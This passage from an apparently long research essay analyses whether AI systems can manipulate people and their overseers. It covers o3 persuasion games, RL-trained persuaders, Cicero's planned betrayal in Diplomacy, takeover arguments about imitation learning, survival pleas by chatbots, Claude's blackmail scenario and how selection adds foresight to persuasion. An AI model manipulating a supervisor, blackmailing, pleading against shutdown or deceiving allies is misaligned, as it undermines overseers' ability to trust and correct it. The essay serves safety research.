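Some people may have changed their choice just to please the persuader. When two proposals looked equally good, a person could switch without losing anything, while the bot kept its earlier preference. In 20% of the games in the second experiment, the person and the bot would have made different choices that looked equally good on the information available. In another 19%, the person's choice was better than the bot's once all the facts were counted, and it was never worse. Many of these people were persuaded without being harmed, so the results are weaker evidence of manipulation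 than of influence.

Other people may have responded to details that o3 made up. One scenario, about ocean energy, specified only how the proposals would affect energy production, marine life and coastal incomes. When a target asked how o3's proposal would help marine life, o3 described floating devices with light moorings, textured frames that acted as artificial reefs, and a fund for restoring kelp beds. In the school-lunch scenario, it cited rates of food waste and the advice of dietitians. Such claims need only be plausible, so a model can produce them without knowing anything about the listener.

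This resembles the large opinion experiments, where models persuaded people by supplying many factual claims, some of them false. But volume alone doesn't explain the results here, because o3's advantage in the second experiment remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of facts each persuader disclosed and the length of the messages. Longer messages were associated with less success.

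Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive responses, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. They acknowledge that behaviour alone can't establish this. A model trained on cooperative human conversation might do badly because the bot is an odd conversational partner. Limited memory or weak general planning could produce the same scores. In a check of 74 messages, the classifier also missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed information, though people and o3 both played through it.

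Whatever the mechanism, a high persuasion score is poor evidence that a system has a detailed model of its listener or uses one to plan. o3 did badly at the planning game but could still change people's minds, so a low planning score doesn't show that a system can't persuade. A developer would need to test both planning and persuasion to learn whether a model could manipulate an overseer.

Which result matters more for an overseer depends on how the overseer behaves. An overseer who talks freely and likes to be agreeable resembles the human targets, and a model might persuade them without much planning, while one who says little, ignores rhetoric and decides by fixed criteria is closer to the bot. Moore and colleagues expect people to be better than models like o3 at persuading listeners who think carefully about what they hear, but they haven't tested this.

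### A small model with a predictor of objections

If models persuade without paying much attention to the listener, giving them a model of the listener might make them even more persuasive. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) tested this with two small language models, each with about 3 billion weights. Before each message, the persuader received three objections the listener might hold, which it had generated itself, and an estimate of how strongly the listener agreed with each. A separate classifier, trained on earlier debates, produced the estimates from the conversation.

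The researchers then trained the persuader by reinforcement learning. The reward was the change in the listener's stated agreement after its next reply, so training optimised only for the next reaction. The listeners were other language models, which the researchers had told to start out opposed to the claim. The table shows how far the persuaders moved the listeners on a 100-point scale, averaged over three listeners and three sets of topics.

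| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reward training only | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reward training and predictions | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reward training only | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reward training and predictions | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.3 |

Both small models with predictions did better than GPT-4o. The Qwen version only narrowly beat DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times its size, while the Llama version clearly beat it. But most of the Llama version's improvement came from reward training. The predictions added just under 3 points to each model.

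The predictions did not help without training. When the researchers added them to the untrained Qwen model's instructions, its score against the main listener fell slightly, from 8.4 to 8.2. After training with them, the model scored 19.2.

The estimates of agreement mattered more than the list of objections, and the Qwen version was much less persuasive without the estimates. Replacing the classifier's estimates with the listener's true opinions made little difference. But the classifier had been trained only on debates with another Qwen model as the listener. Against a Llama listener, the Qwen version did slightly worse with the predictions than with reward training alone, on all three sets of topics. A model that fits one listener may lead a persuader to misjudge another, much as the simulated partner in the negotiation experiment led the network to misjudge people.

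These results also don't show that the method would work on people. Han and colleagues had people read 100 of the debates and judge where the listening model stood at the end, and their judgements matched the model's own answer 78% of the time. This shows only that the model's stated opinion fitted what it had said in the debate.

The next-reaction reward didn't prevent gains over longer conversations. When the researchers extended the debates from three turns each to ten, the Qwen version with predictions kept gaining, while the version with reward training alone levelled off. Choosing a good message each turn for a listener the model understands well may achieve much of what a longer plan would, at least when the listener has no reason to be suspicious.

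### Winning by strategy with weaker persuasion

If planning and persuasive skill are separate, some systems should plan well and persuade badly. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, may be one. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances, then move at the same time and often betray each other.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They asked the human players for their planned moves before the negotiations to see whose messages changed those plans. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players.

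They also had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. The messages were normal in some games and random ones from old games in others. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The best kind of communication added only 0.2 more than random messages did. This suggests that Cicero's strength came mainly from choosing good moves, though it doesn't show how much messages would matter against people.

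*AI Deception* (2023) gives a less innocent account of Cicero. It describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to betray England and then made an alliance with England. Because the plan came before the alliance, it is hard to argue that Cicero merely changed its mind. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can plan a betrayal and still be worse than people at persuading others.

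### Newer models

Moore and colleagues tested a version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, so it is now an old model. Nobody appears to have published results from the three-proposal game with models from 2026. The closest recent experiments test parts of the skill, mostly on models from 2025.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally test, in which a model predicts where a character will look. Here the model had to make characters hold particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make someone wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could let them see the machine there, send them out and then move it. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once.

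GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. On tasks that required creating a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. All the models, like the human participants, succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones.

This is a big improvement in planning over beliefs, but the tasks don't test what o3 failed to do. The characters went wherever the model sent them, and their beliefs depended only on what they had seen, so the model never had to ask them anything. That makes the tasks more like the revealed condition, where o3 had already outperformed people.

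The experiment also gives another reason not to judge a model's planning by how well it answers questions. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a set of questions about who believed what. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 of the false-belief tasks but succeeded on 74 of those tasks when it had to create the beliefs itself.

Inferring beliefs from conversation may still be difficult for models. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read persuasive dialogues and identify the listener's state of mind. GPT-5 correctly judged whether the listener was unwilling, unsure or willing 72% of the time, but scored only 22% on the beliefs behind that attitude. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% and 18%. A model with 8 billion weights scored 55% on beliefs when it could consult similar examples labelled by people.

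Those low scores may exaggerate the weakness. The examples came from the same collection as the test, so they could have taught the small model how the labellers described beliefs as well as how to infer them. Even without examples, the small model scored 39%, well above the much more capable GPT-5, which suggests that the test partly measures agreement with the labellers' conventions. The test also involved no attempt to persuade anyone.

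A current model would probably do better than o3 at the original game. The necessary behaviour is simple to describe. The persuader has to ask what the listener knows and wants before revealing anything, and o1-preview did this when the format made the choice explicit. The agent in the UK institute's test also learned about the software maintainers before it tried to pressure one of them. The 6% score, which comes from one 2025 model, is therefore weak evidence of how well current systems can plan when they don't yet know what a listener knows and wants.

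## What imitation alone can produce

Most of the models in these experiments had learned from rewards as well as from human text, so their scores don't measure what imitation alone would achieve. A pure imitator is trained only to write what people would have written, and is used without anyone picking the best of its outputs, because that selection would add some foresight. It could produce all four kinds of manipulation at least occasionally, because people do.

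### Human rates and human skill

A perfect imitator manipulates about as often as people do in similar circumstances. If one fundraiser in fifty shames visitors into giving, the imitator will shame about one visitor in fifty. Its skill also comes from the people it copies. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to become more capable than those people. But it can be much faster than they are, which matters for mass persuasion. One AI's lead over elite debaters disappeared once researchers limited it to human length and pace.

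An AI needs little more to shift public opinion than the ability to imitate human writing and someone to ask it for messages. Flattery also comes partly from imitation. Models trained only on text moved towards an answer the user had suggested, but mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected.

Imitation alone can produce some of engagement capture, but not all of it. A chatbot can copy a lover's plea to stay from a novel, and a single scripted line was enough to hold people for more than a minute. It could also copy a con artist's habit of looking for lonely people. But a chatbot that only imitates could not discover a new sign of susceptibility. The chatbot trained on ratings found one when it learned to target users who liked red.

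Manipulating an overseer is harder to classify because it can mean anything from one desperate message to a campaign lasting weeks.

### Why an imitator probably wouldn't take over

The best-developed case for the safety of imitation concerns a much larger danger than manipulation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

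- No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few people who did so would accept human extinction.
- An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one.
- An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

They add that training pushes such a system to become indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target in this respect. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe should therefore have to justify every step that would lead to it.

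One weakness is that nobody has ever had the power to take over the world, so we have no record of what people would do with it. This matters less if imitation can't give a system that power.

The argument does much less to rule out manipulation, because people often manipulate each other, and a system that accurately imitated human workers would sometimes mislead its supervisors. The argument implies only that the system would manipulate people at roughly human rates and with roughly human skill at most, and a skilled human can sometimes win over a supervisor.

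Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking control for its own ends. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and a part of the system that made those choices in order to predict accurately might learn that controlling humanity would help it do so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction. They argue that the part has no reason to seek influence outside that computation, because amodel of the world in which its choices affect nothing else is simpler and fits all its experience.

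Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way, and might use it to seek control. Cohen and Hutter answer that people reason a bit lazily, which is nothing like an all-out search for the best plan. They also point out that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. If part of an imitator works out which emails would get computers built, the computers won't get built unless something sends those emails.

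David Krueger objects that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "do this as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first instead of the second. The reply is that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result, and a good predictor would distinguish the two.

Paul Christiano raised a stranger possibility, though he said only that it might be correct. A predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings elsewhere, who would insert well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter say that a predictor would give more weight to the simpler explanation without those beings.

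The fifth objection adapts an argument about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that training won't change it, and then pursues its own aims once people use it. Cohen and Hutter doubt that an agent inside an imitator would come to believe that anything exists for it beyond the current prediction. They also argue that its only job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. That job takes no intelligence, so training would tend to repurpose the agent's share of the network for something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends partly on how developers build the network.

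These replies make it less likely that an imitator has a hidden aim of its own, but manipulation doesn't require one. The reply about unsent emails is also weaker here, because an agent's messages are sent. If a system imitates someone planning how to win over a supervisor, and its output goes to a real supervisor, writing the next message carries out the plan. The sixth objection, about playing a character, raises the same difficulty.

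### What changes when consequences do the teaching

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees that imitation is comparatively safe but expects AI to move beyond it. An AI that achieves something difficult must have some way of finding the right actions, because choosing at random wouldn't work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it uses what he calls consequentialism, where a system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do the latter.

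Byrnes argues that learning from consequences produces ruthless systems by default. If designers penalise lying, for example, the system learns to avoid getting caught lying. An imitator lies about as often as people would in its position, whereas a ruthless consequentialist lies whenever it expects lying to further its goals.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes estimates that about 99% of what language models can do comes from imitation. He illustrates this with a partly invented example, in which a model's chance of producing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before training to 0.1% after pre-training. Training on approval raises it to 1%, and rewards for correct answers raise it to 30%. Counted in doublings, pre-training supplies

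log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156

of about 164, or 95%. But the last eight doublings turn one success in a thousand into almost one in three. An agent that has only one supervisor, and can't afford many failures, would depend on exactly that part of its training.

Byrnes infers that there are two ways to reach superintelligence. In the first, language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, so they don't go far beyond what people have already worked out, and developers turn to another kind of AI that learns from consequences. In the second, developers find a way for language models to make full use of learning from consequences. Either way, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

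Readers of the essay objected that humans also learn from consequences, yet most aren't ruthless, and that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like values as it learns. One reader thought this more likely than not if developers kept training the model's character alongside its skills. Byrnes replied that open-ended learning needs some objective to separate good new ideas from bad ones, and that enough of this learning would dilute whatever the model had absorbed from human text.

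Manipulation needs a much smaller move away from imitation than superintelligence does. Williams and colleagues' chatbot became harmful after only a few rounds of exploitable feedback. Developers commonly try to limit such changes by penalising a reward-trained model for behaving differently from the imitator it started as. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail to control an advanced system, so an imitator's safety doesn't automatically carry over to a system held close to it.

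### Copying people who were planning

The simplest way for an imitator to produce multi-step manipulation is to copy people who planned it, as the imitating fundraiser did when it helped visitors before asking for money. A copied plan can be flexible, because transcripts show how people treated suspicious visitors and grateful ones, and an imitator can respond differently to each. Within one conversation, this could look very much like planning. The difference between imitation and planning would appear when a visitor reacted in a way that no transcript covered.

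Getting to know a supervisor may be harder to imitate than any single manipulative move. In reply to a reader, Byrnes argued that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a subject, but not the learning in between, at least in a way that carries over to a completely new subject. A supervisor is a smaller subject than a branch of mathematics, and a model can learn a good deal from the emails it is given. Still, if Byrnes is right, an imitator would be better at writing as a colleague who already knows the supervisor than at getting to know the supervisor.

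### Playing a character who schemes

The remaining objection that Cohen and Hutter address comes from a short story by the writer Gwern Branwen. An imitator might conclude that its recent output is the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over the world. They reply that this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write. No human author knows how to take over the world, so the story would describe the takeover only in outline.

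That reply works because nobody has the necessary knowledge. But novelists know how one person deceives another, and they write the deceptive letters as well as describing the plot. If an agent's instructions and emails read like the opening of a thriller, the agent may continue the story by writing such a letter. If its output goes to its supervisor, a letter that would be convincing in the novel would also be convincing to the supervisor.

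A simple calculation shows how much the setting matters. Suppose an imitator treats its context as ordinary office work with probability 0.95 and as a story about a scheming AI with probability 0.05. Office workers manipulate in 1% of such situations and the fictional AI in 80%. The imitator then manipulates with probability

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.05.

About four fifths of that comes from the story. If a more dramatic context makes the two readings equally likely, the probability rises to about 0.41, though the system hasn't changed. The numbers are invented, but they fit Kutasov and colleagues' view that Claude largely treated the blackmail scenario as a dramatic story.

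A chatbot's plea for survival is hard to interpret because it sounds so much like evidence that the chatbot wants to survive. In an essay on persuasion, Barnes imagined companies fighting regulation by having companion chatbots tell users that they were afraid of being modified or shut down. One reader asked GPT-3, an early model that OpenAI had originally trained only to predict text, what it thought of such regulation. In five runs, it supported the regulation twice, opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once.

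GPT-3 objected in two of five runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. But this split is what one would expect from a system that copies both sides of a public argument. A system with a settled interest in surviving would have a reason to object every time, unless it was hiding that interest.

An imitator can write a moving plea for its life without any interest in surviving, because human writing contains many characters who beg for their lives and many machines that fear being switched off. The plea might still persuade an overseer, who can't tell from the words what produced them. The reader who ran the trial expected chatbots to start out divided and then move towards whatever people rewarded. If users gave higher ratings to chatbots that talked about their fears, training would make such talk more common, even if it began as imitation.

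### Planning that prediction rewards

The third way is for an imitator to develop its own ability to plan because planning helps it predict. Some text is hard to predict without working out what will come later in it. A model that could plan ahead like a strategist would better predict what a strategist writes next.

Chess provides the clearest evidence that a network can learn to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network in Leela, a strong chess program, without the search that Leela normally uses to explore possible moves. The researchers altered the network's internal activity while it solved tactical puzzles. Changing what it represented about the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of the first move. The network was therefore using information about its future moves,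 though the researchers didn't test whether it compared several possible sequences.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several possible lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, or tendencies to favor moves that are usually good, can override the look-ahead.

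Leela is only partly an imitator. It copied a planner, since it learned by predicting the moves that a search program preferred in games Leela played against itself. But that planner searched for wins, and chess has fixed rules and complete information.

Language models show weaker signs of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to that word so that it fits (backward planning).

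In the simplest test, a model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it reaches the noun. Of the Qwen-3 models examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, did this reliably. The smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal features that stood for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model was using them to choose the article.

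Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planned rhyme inside the larger models, the second line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models planned which word to end on but, apart from some short phrases such as "in the night", showed little sign of choosing the preceding words to fit it. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did both, preparing a whole line to end in "rabbit".

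Backward planning is the part that multi-step manipulation needs, since the manipulator has to choose earlier messages to make a later one work.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets in three families of models. They could predict the coming rhyme from the larger models' internal activity at the line break. To test whether the models used that information, they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions, but had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models used the first line's last word when they produced the rhyme. Being able to predict a future word from a model's internal activity is therefore weak evidence that the model is planning, and larger models don't necessarily plan.

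*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models kept information about correct continuations they didn't use. A system would need such information to compare alternatives.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why imitation might produce so little planning. During pre-training, a model predicts each word from the preceding words in a text that a person wrote. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", its next prediction still follows the "an" in the text. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so it is under more pressure to plan.

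The Qwen models had further training after pre-training, so they weren't pure imitators. They were also fairly small, and planning generally increased with size, so today's leading models may plan further ahead. But a rhyme is only about eight words or word fragments away, while a supervisor's decision may be weeks away and depends on another mind. The theorem on world models doesn't show that imitation can produce planning of that kind, because it applies to agents that are already competent at many multi-step goals.

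### Departures from the text

A copied plan can also fail because small mistakes take the conversation somewhere the training text never went. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it's in situations that the expert would have reached. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.01, that is

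- 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 mistakes in a conversation of three messages
- 10² × 0.01 = 1 mistake in a conversation of ten.

If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the figures would be only 0.03 and 0.1. The bound is higher because one wrong message can make a supervisor suspicious, and an imitator with no examples of how to recover may get every later message wrong. The bound is slightly pessimistic, since even if the first mistake made every later message wrong, the average would be about 0.06 wrong messages out of three and 0.53 out of ten.

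*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation isn't necessarily badly suited to long tasks, although the result above had long suggested it was. The paper analyses the standard way of training language models, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. It measures how often an imitator departs from the expert at any point in a task, instead of averaging its mistakes over steps. A model that uses the same weights at every step can learn from all the extra steps in a longer demonstration.

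For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the imitator's expected loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no more than

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest total reward the task can give, N is the number of possible policies the imitator could learn, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the reward depends only on whether the supervisor finally grants permission, R is 1 whether the campaign takes three messages or thirty.

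The result is less favourable for experts who, like people, don't always make the same choice. If the only reward comes at the end, longer tasks still don't increase the loss, but it shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added. If every step brings its own reward, a task ten times as long can require a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also tested simulated walking and an Atari game, and imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

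A shortage of examples may therefore limit copied campaigns more than their length does. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour and learn from many complete demonstrations. Human text contains plenty of persuasive letters but few complete records of someone spending weeks winning over a supervisor. Until recent years, it also contained no real examples of an AI agent whose supervisor could read its logs and switch it off. Fiction fills some of that gap, but writers can make schemes succeed that would fail in reality.

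An imitator could reduce its mistakes by asking a person what to do when it was unsure. For this kind of imitator, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the human in charge. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. The guarantee is reassuring about disasters that people almost never cause, but less so about things people often do, such as flattering a boss.

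The table separates a single message to an overseer from a long campaign, because imitation supplies much more of what the single message needs.

| Risk | What imitation suffices for | How often and how well | What probably needs more than imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting public opinion | Persuasive messages on almost any subject | Whenever someone asks, with human skill and at much greater speed | Finding approaches that work better than any people have used |
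| Flattery | Leaning towards an answer the user suggests | Often, but usually without abandoning a correct answer when challenged | Most of the tendency to give way under pressure |
| Engagement capture | Cliffhangers, guilt and pleas to stay | Occasionally, or regularly if instructions or a character call for it | Discovering new signs of which users are susceptible |
| One message to an overseer | A plea, a lie or a threat | Rarely in ordinary work and more often when the context resembles fiction, with a human author's skill | Choosing the message because it will work on this overseer |
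| A long campaign to win over an overseer | Familiar sequences, such as doing favours before asking for one | Probably rarely, and less reliably as events depart from the training text | Adapting to one person for weeks in pursuit of a lasting aim |

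## How selecting among imitated messages adds foresight

A pure imitator sends the first message it writes. If a developer discards messages that don't work, the remaining ones reflect how listeners react, and the stricter the selection, the more the result resembles planning. The developer can move a model along this range from imitation to planning by training it only on conversations that succeeded, asking it for the kind of text that leads to success, or having it draft several messages and keeping the most promising.

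### Copying only what worked

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), an example of success-filtered imitation, trained small language models on about 1,700 successful persuasion dialogues produced by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The charity's chatbot shows what filtering does. Of the human fundraisers it copied, 30% helped first and got donations from 48% of visitors, while the rest asked at once and got them from 20%. Overall, 28.4% of conversations succeeded. If the developer keeps only those, the share in which the fundraiser helped first is

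0.3 × 0.48 / 0.284 ≈ 0.51.

A chatbot that imitates the remaining conversations gets donations from about 34 in 100 visitors instead of 28, even though it never compares the two approaches.

The developer can then collect the new chatbot's conversations and filter again. Each round multiplies the odds of helping first by 0.48/0.20 = 2.4, so after five rounds the chatbot helps first 97% of the time. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, repeated filtering leads to the best policy that uses only actions the original system sometimes took. If no fundraiser had ever helped first, filtering could not have taught the chatbot to do so.

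*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that exact filtering never lowers the success rate, and that the gain depends on how much success varies among the actions a system already takes. If a system equally often uses two approaches that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of filtering raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. This may be one reason imitating highly persuasive conversations added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments.

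Filtering whole conversations also keeps weak messages that happened to appear in successful ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to fix this by reading a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn, so that training could reward the messages that changed those beliefs.

There is no sharp boundary between filtered imitation and learning from reward. Russo showed that filtered imitation becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, if developers collect fresh conversations after every small adjustment to the model.

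### Asking for text that leads to success

A developer can also keep the failures, label every conversation with its outcome, and train the model on all of them. When the model is then given the label "donated", it writes what usually appears in conversations with that label. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model would help first 51% of the time, the same as if it had learned only from the successes. This is a kind of foresight, because the model fits its opening to an ending that hasn't happened yet, but it doesn't have to work out which opening is best.

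Someone using an ordinary language model can describe the desired outcome in the prompt, for instance with a heading that introduces the transcript of a fundraiser who won a large donation. But as *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out, a prompt can only specify what text the model sees, not what is true in the world. Such a heading could appear above a real transcript or in an advertisement for a sales course. The model writes whatever seems likely to follow the heading, which may not persuade anyone.

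### When luck looks like skill

A successful conversation shows what the persuader did and also how the listener happened to respond. In the charity example, helping wins a visitor's trust 70% of the time. But among the helpful conversations that ended in a donation, the visitor trusted the fundraiser in

0.7 × 0.6 / 0.48 = 87.5%

of cases. The chatbot can copy the help, but it can't copy the unusually trusting visitors.

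This can do damage when some failures are worse than others. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, described a game with a safe option that always pays 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the training data contain each option equally often, a third of the games that paid 1 came from that gamble. A model asked to earn 1 will therefore choose it a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it has. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks where chance affects outcomes in this way.

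Russo's theorem still holds, because it concerns only the rate of success as the developer defines it. Here the developer defines success as "earned 1", which ignores how much the failures lost. An agent seeking a supervisor's permission could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a patient explanation and a desperate plea each work half the time, but a failed plea gets the agent shut down. Both appear equally often among the successes, so an agent trained on them would learn nothing about the danger of pleading.

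A stricter standard for success can make this worse. In one of Russo's simulations, 99 options had volatile results averaging 0.5 and one reliably gave about 0.9. Raising the threshold for success helped at first by favouring the reliable option, but very high thresholds favoured the volatile options, which occasionally did extremely well. Paster and colleagues' remedy is to group similar attempts and ask the model for a good average result. This raised its score in the gambling game from about zero to the maximum of 1.

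### The best of sixteen drafts

In best-of-n selection, a model drafts n messages independently, a predictor scores them, and the system sends the highest-scoring one. The opinion experiments used a reward model to select replies this way, and the negotiating network used simulated dialogues to score its drafts.

Suppose that one imitated message in twenty would move a particular listener, and that the predictor always recognises such a message. The best of 16 fails only if none of the drafts would have worked, so it succeeds with probability

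1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

The model writes no better than before, but the system is now eleven times as likely to persuade this listener.

Researchers often measure how far selection takes a system from imitation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each message the system sends, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average these logarithms. The usual formula for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for 16 drafts gives

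ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A divergence of 1.84 nats means that selection has made the messages sent about six times as likely, on a geometric average.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula gives only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when the same draft is unlikely to come up twice and no two different drafts get the same score, and it becomes exact in the limit where drafts never repeat. In the example, the predictor says only whether a draft will work, so there are many ties. If the system breaks them at random, the true divergence is

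0.56 × ln(0.56 / 0.05) + 0.44 × ln(0.44 / 0.95) ≈ 1.01 nats.

It can't exceed ln 20 ≈ 3 nats, however many drafts the model writes, because at that limit every message sent is persuasive.

Finding a rare message by selection can take many drafts. To have an even chance of drafting something that people write once in a million attempts, a model would need about 700,000 drafts, while a planner might work out what the message had to achieve and write it directly. But developers can do much of this searching in advance by training a model on the selected messages, as Meta did with Llama 2. The trained model's first drafts then resemble those messages.

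### A predictor with blind spots

Real predictors make mistakes, and the more drafts a system generates, the more likely it is that one of them triggers a mistake. Suppose that one draft in a hundred is a trap, which the predictor scores above everything else but which puts the listener off. The system then selects a persuasive draft only if the drafts include at least one persuasive draft and no traps. With n drafts, the probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.94ⁿ.

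| Drafts | Success with a perfect predictor | Success with a predictor that falls for traps | Upper limit on divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 3.17 |
| 256 | Almost 1 | 0.08 | 4.55 |

More drafts always help when the predictor is perfect, meaning that it ranks every draft correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no other predictor can do better in best-of-n selection. With the flawed predictor, success peaks at about 0.59 with 35 drafts and then falls sharply.

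Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off in general. Generating more drafts makes a good one more likely, but the possible loss from the predictor's errors grows with the square root of the number of drafts. They also proved that performance does get worse in this way in some cases.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on reasoning problems. On school mathematics, a small Llama model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then lowered the scores of drafts that looked unlike the model's typical answers, since the predictor is least reliable on those. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems with 512 drafts to 81.1%.

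An agent trying to influence a supervisor could use the same remedy, but it would have more trouble checking whether the remedy worked. Researchers can mark thousands of mathematics answers and see when extra drafts stop helping, whereas the agent may learn that its predictor was wrong only when the supervisor becomes suspicious.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit selection, called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it only imitates, and as q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the best action it can find.

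With q = 0.1, a quantilizer chooses only from the top tenth of messages, which have a total probability of 0.1 under imitation. This makes each message in that group ten times as likely and rules out nearly everything else. A disastrous message that people would write once in 10,000 attempts therefore appears at most once in 1,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which messages are disastrous. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

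In the example with a perfect predictor, the persuasive messages are a twentieth of the total and all fall in the top tenth. They make up half of that tenth, so the quantilizer succeeds half the time. Best-of-10 selection also makes any message at most ten times as likely, but it succeeds only 40% of the time. If some messages were traps, the quantilizer would still succeed half the time and would send a trap 10% of the time, whereas best-of-256 selection would send one 92% of the time.

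Like imitation, a quantilizer offers less protection against things that people do often. If one fundraiser in fifty shames visitors into giving, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth could shame as many as one visitor in five.

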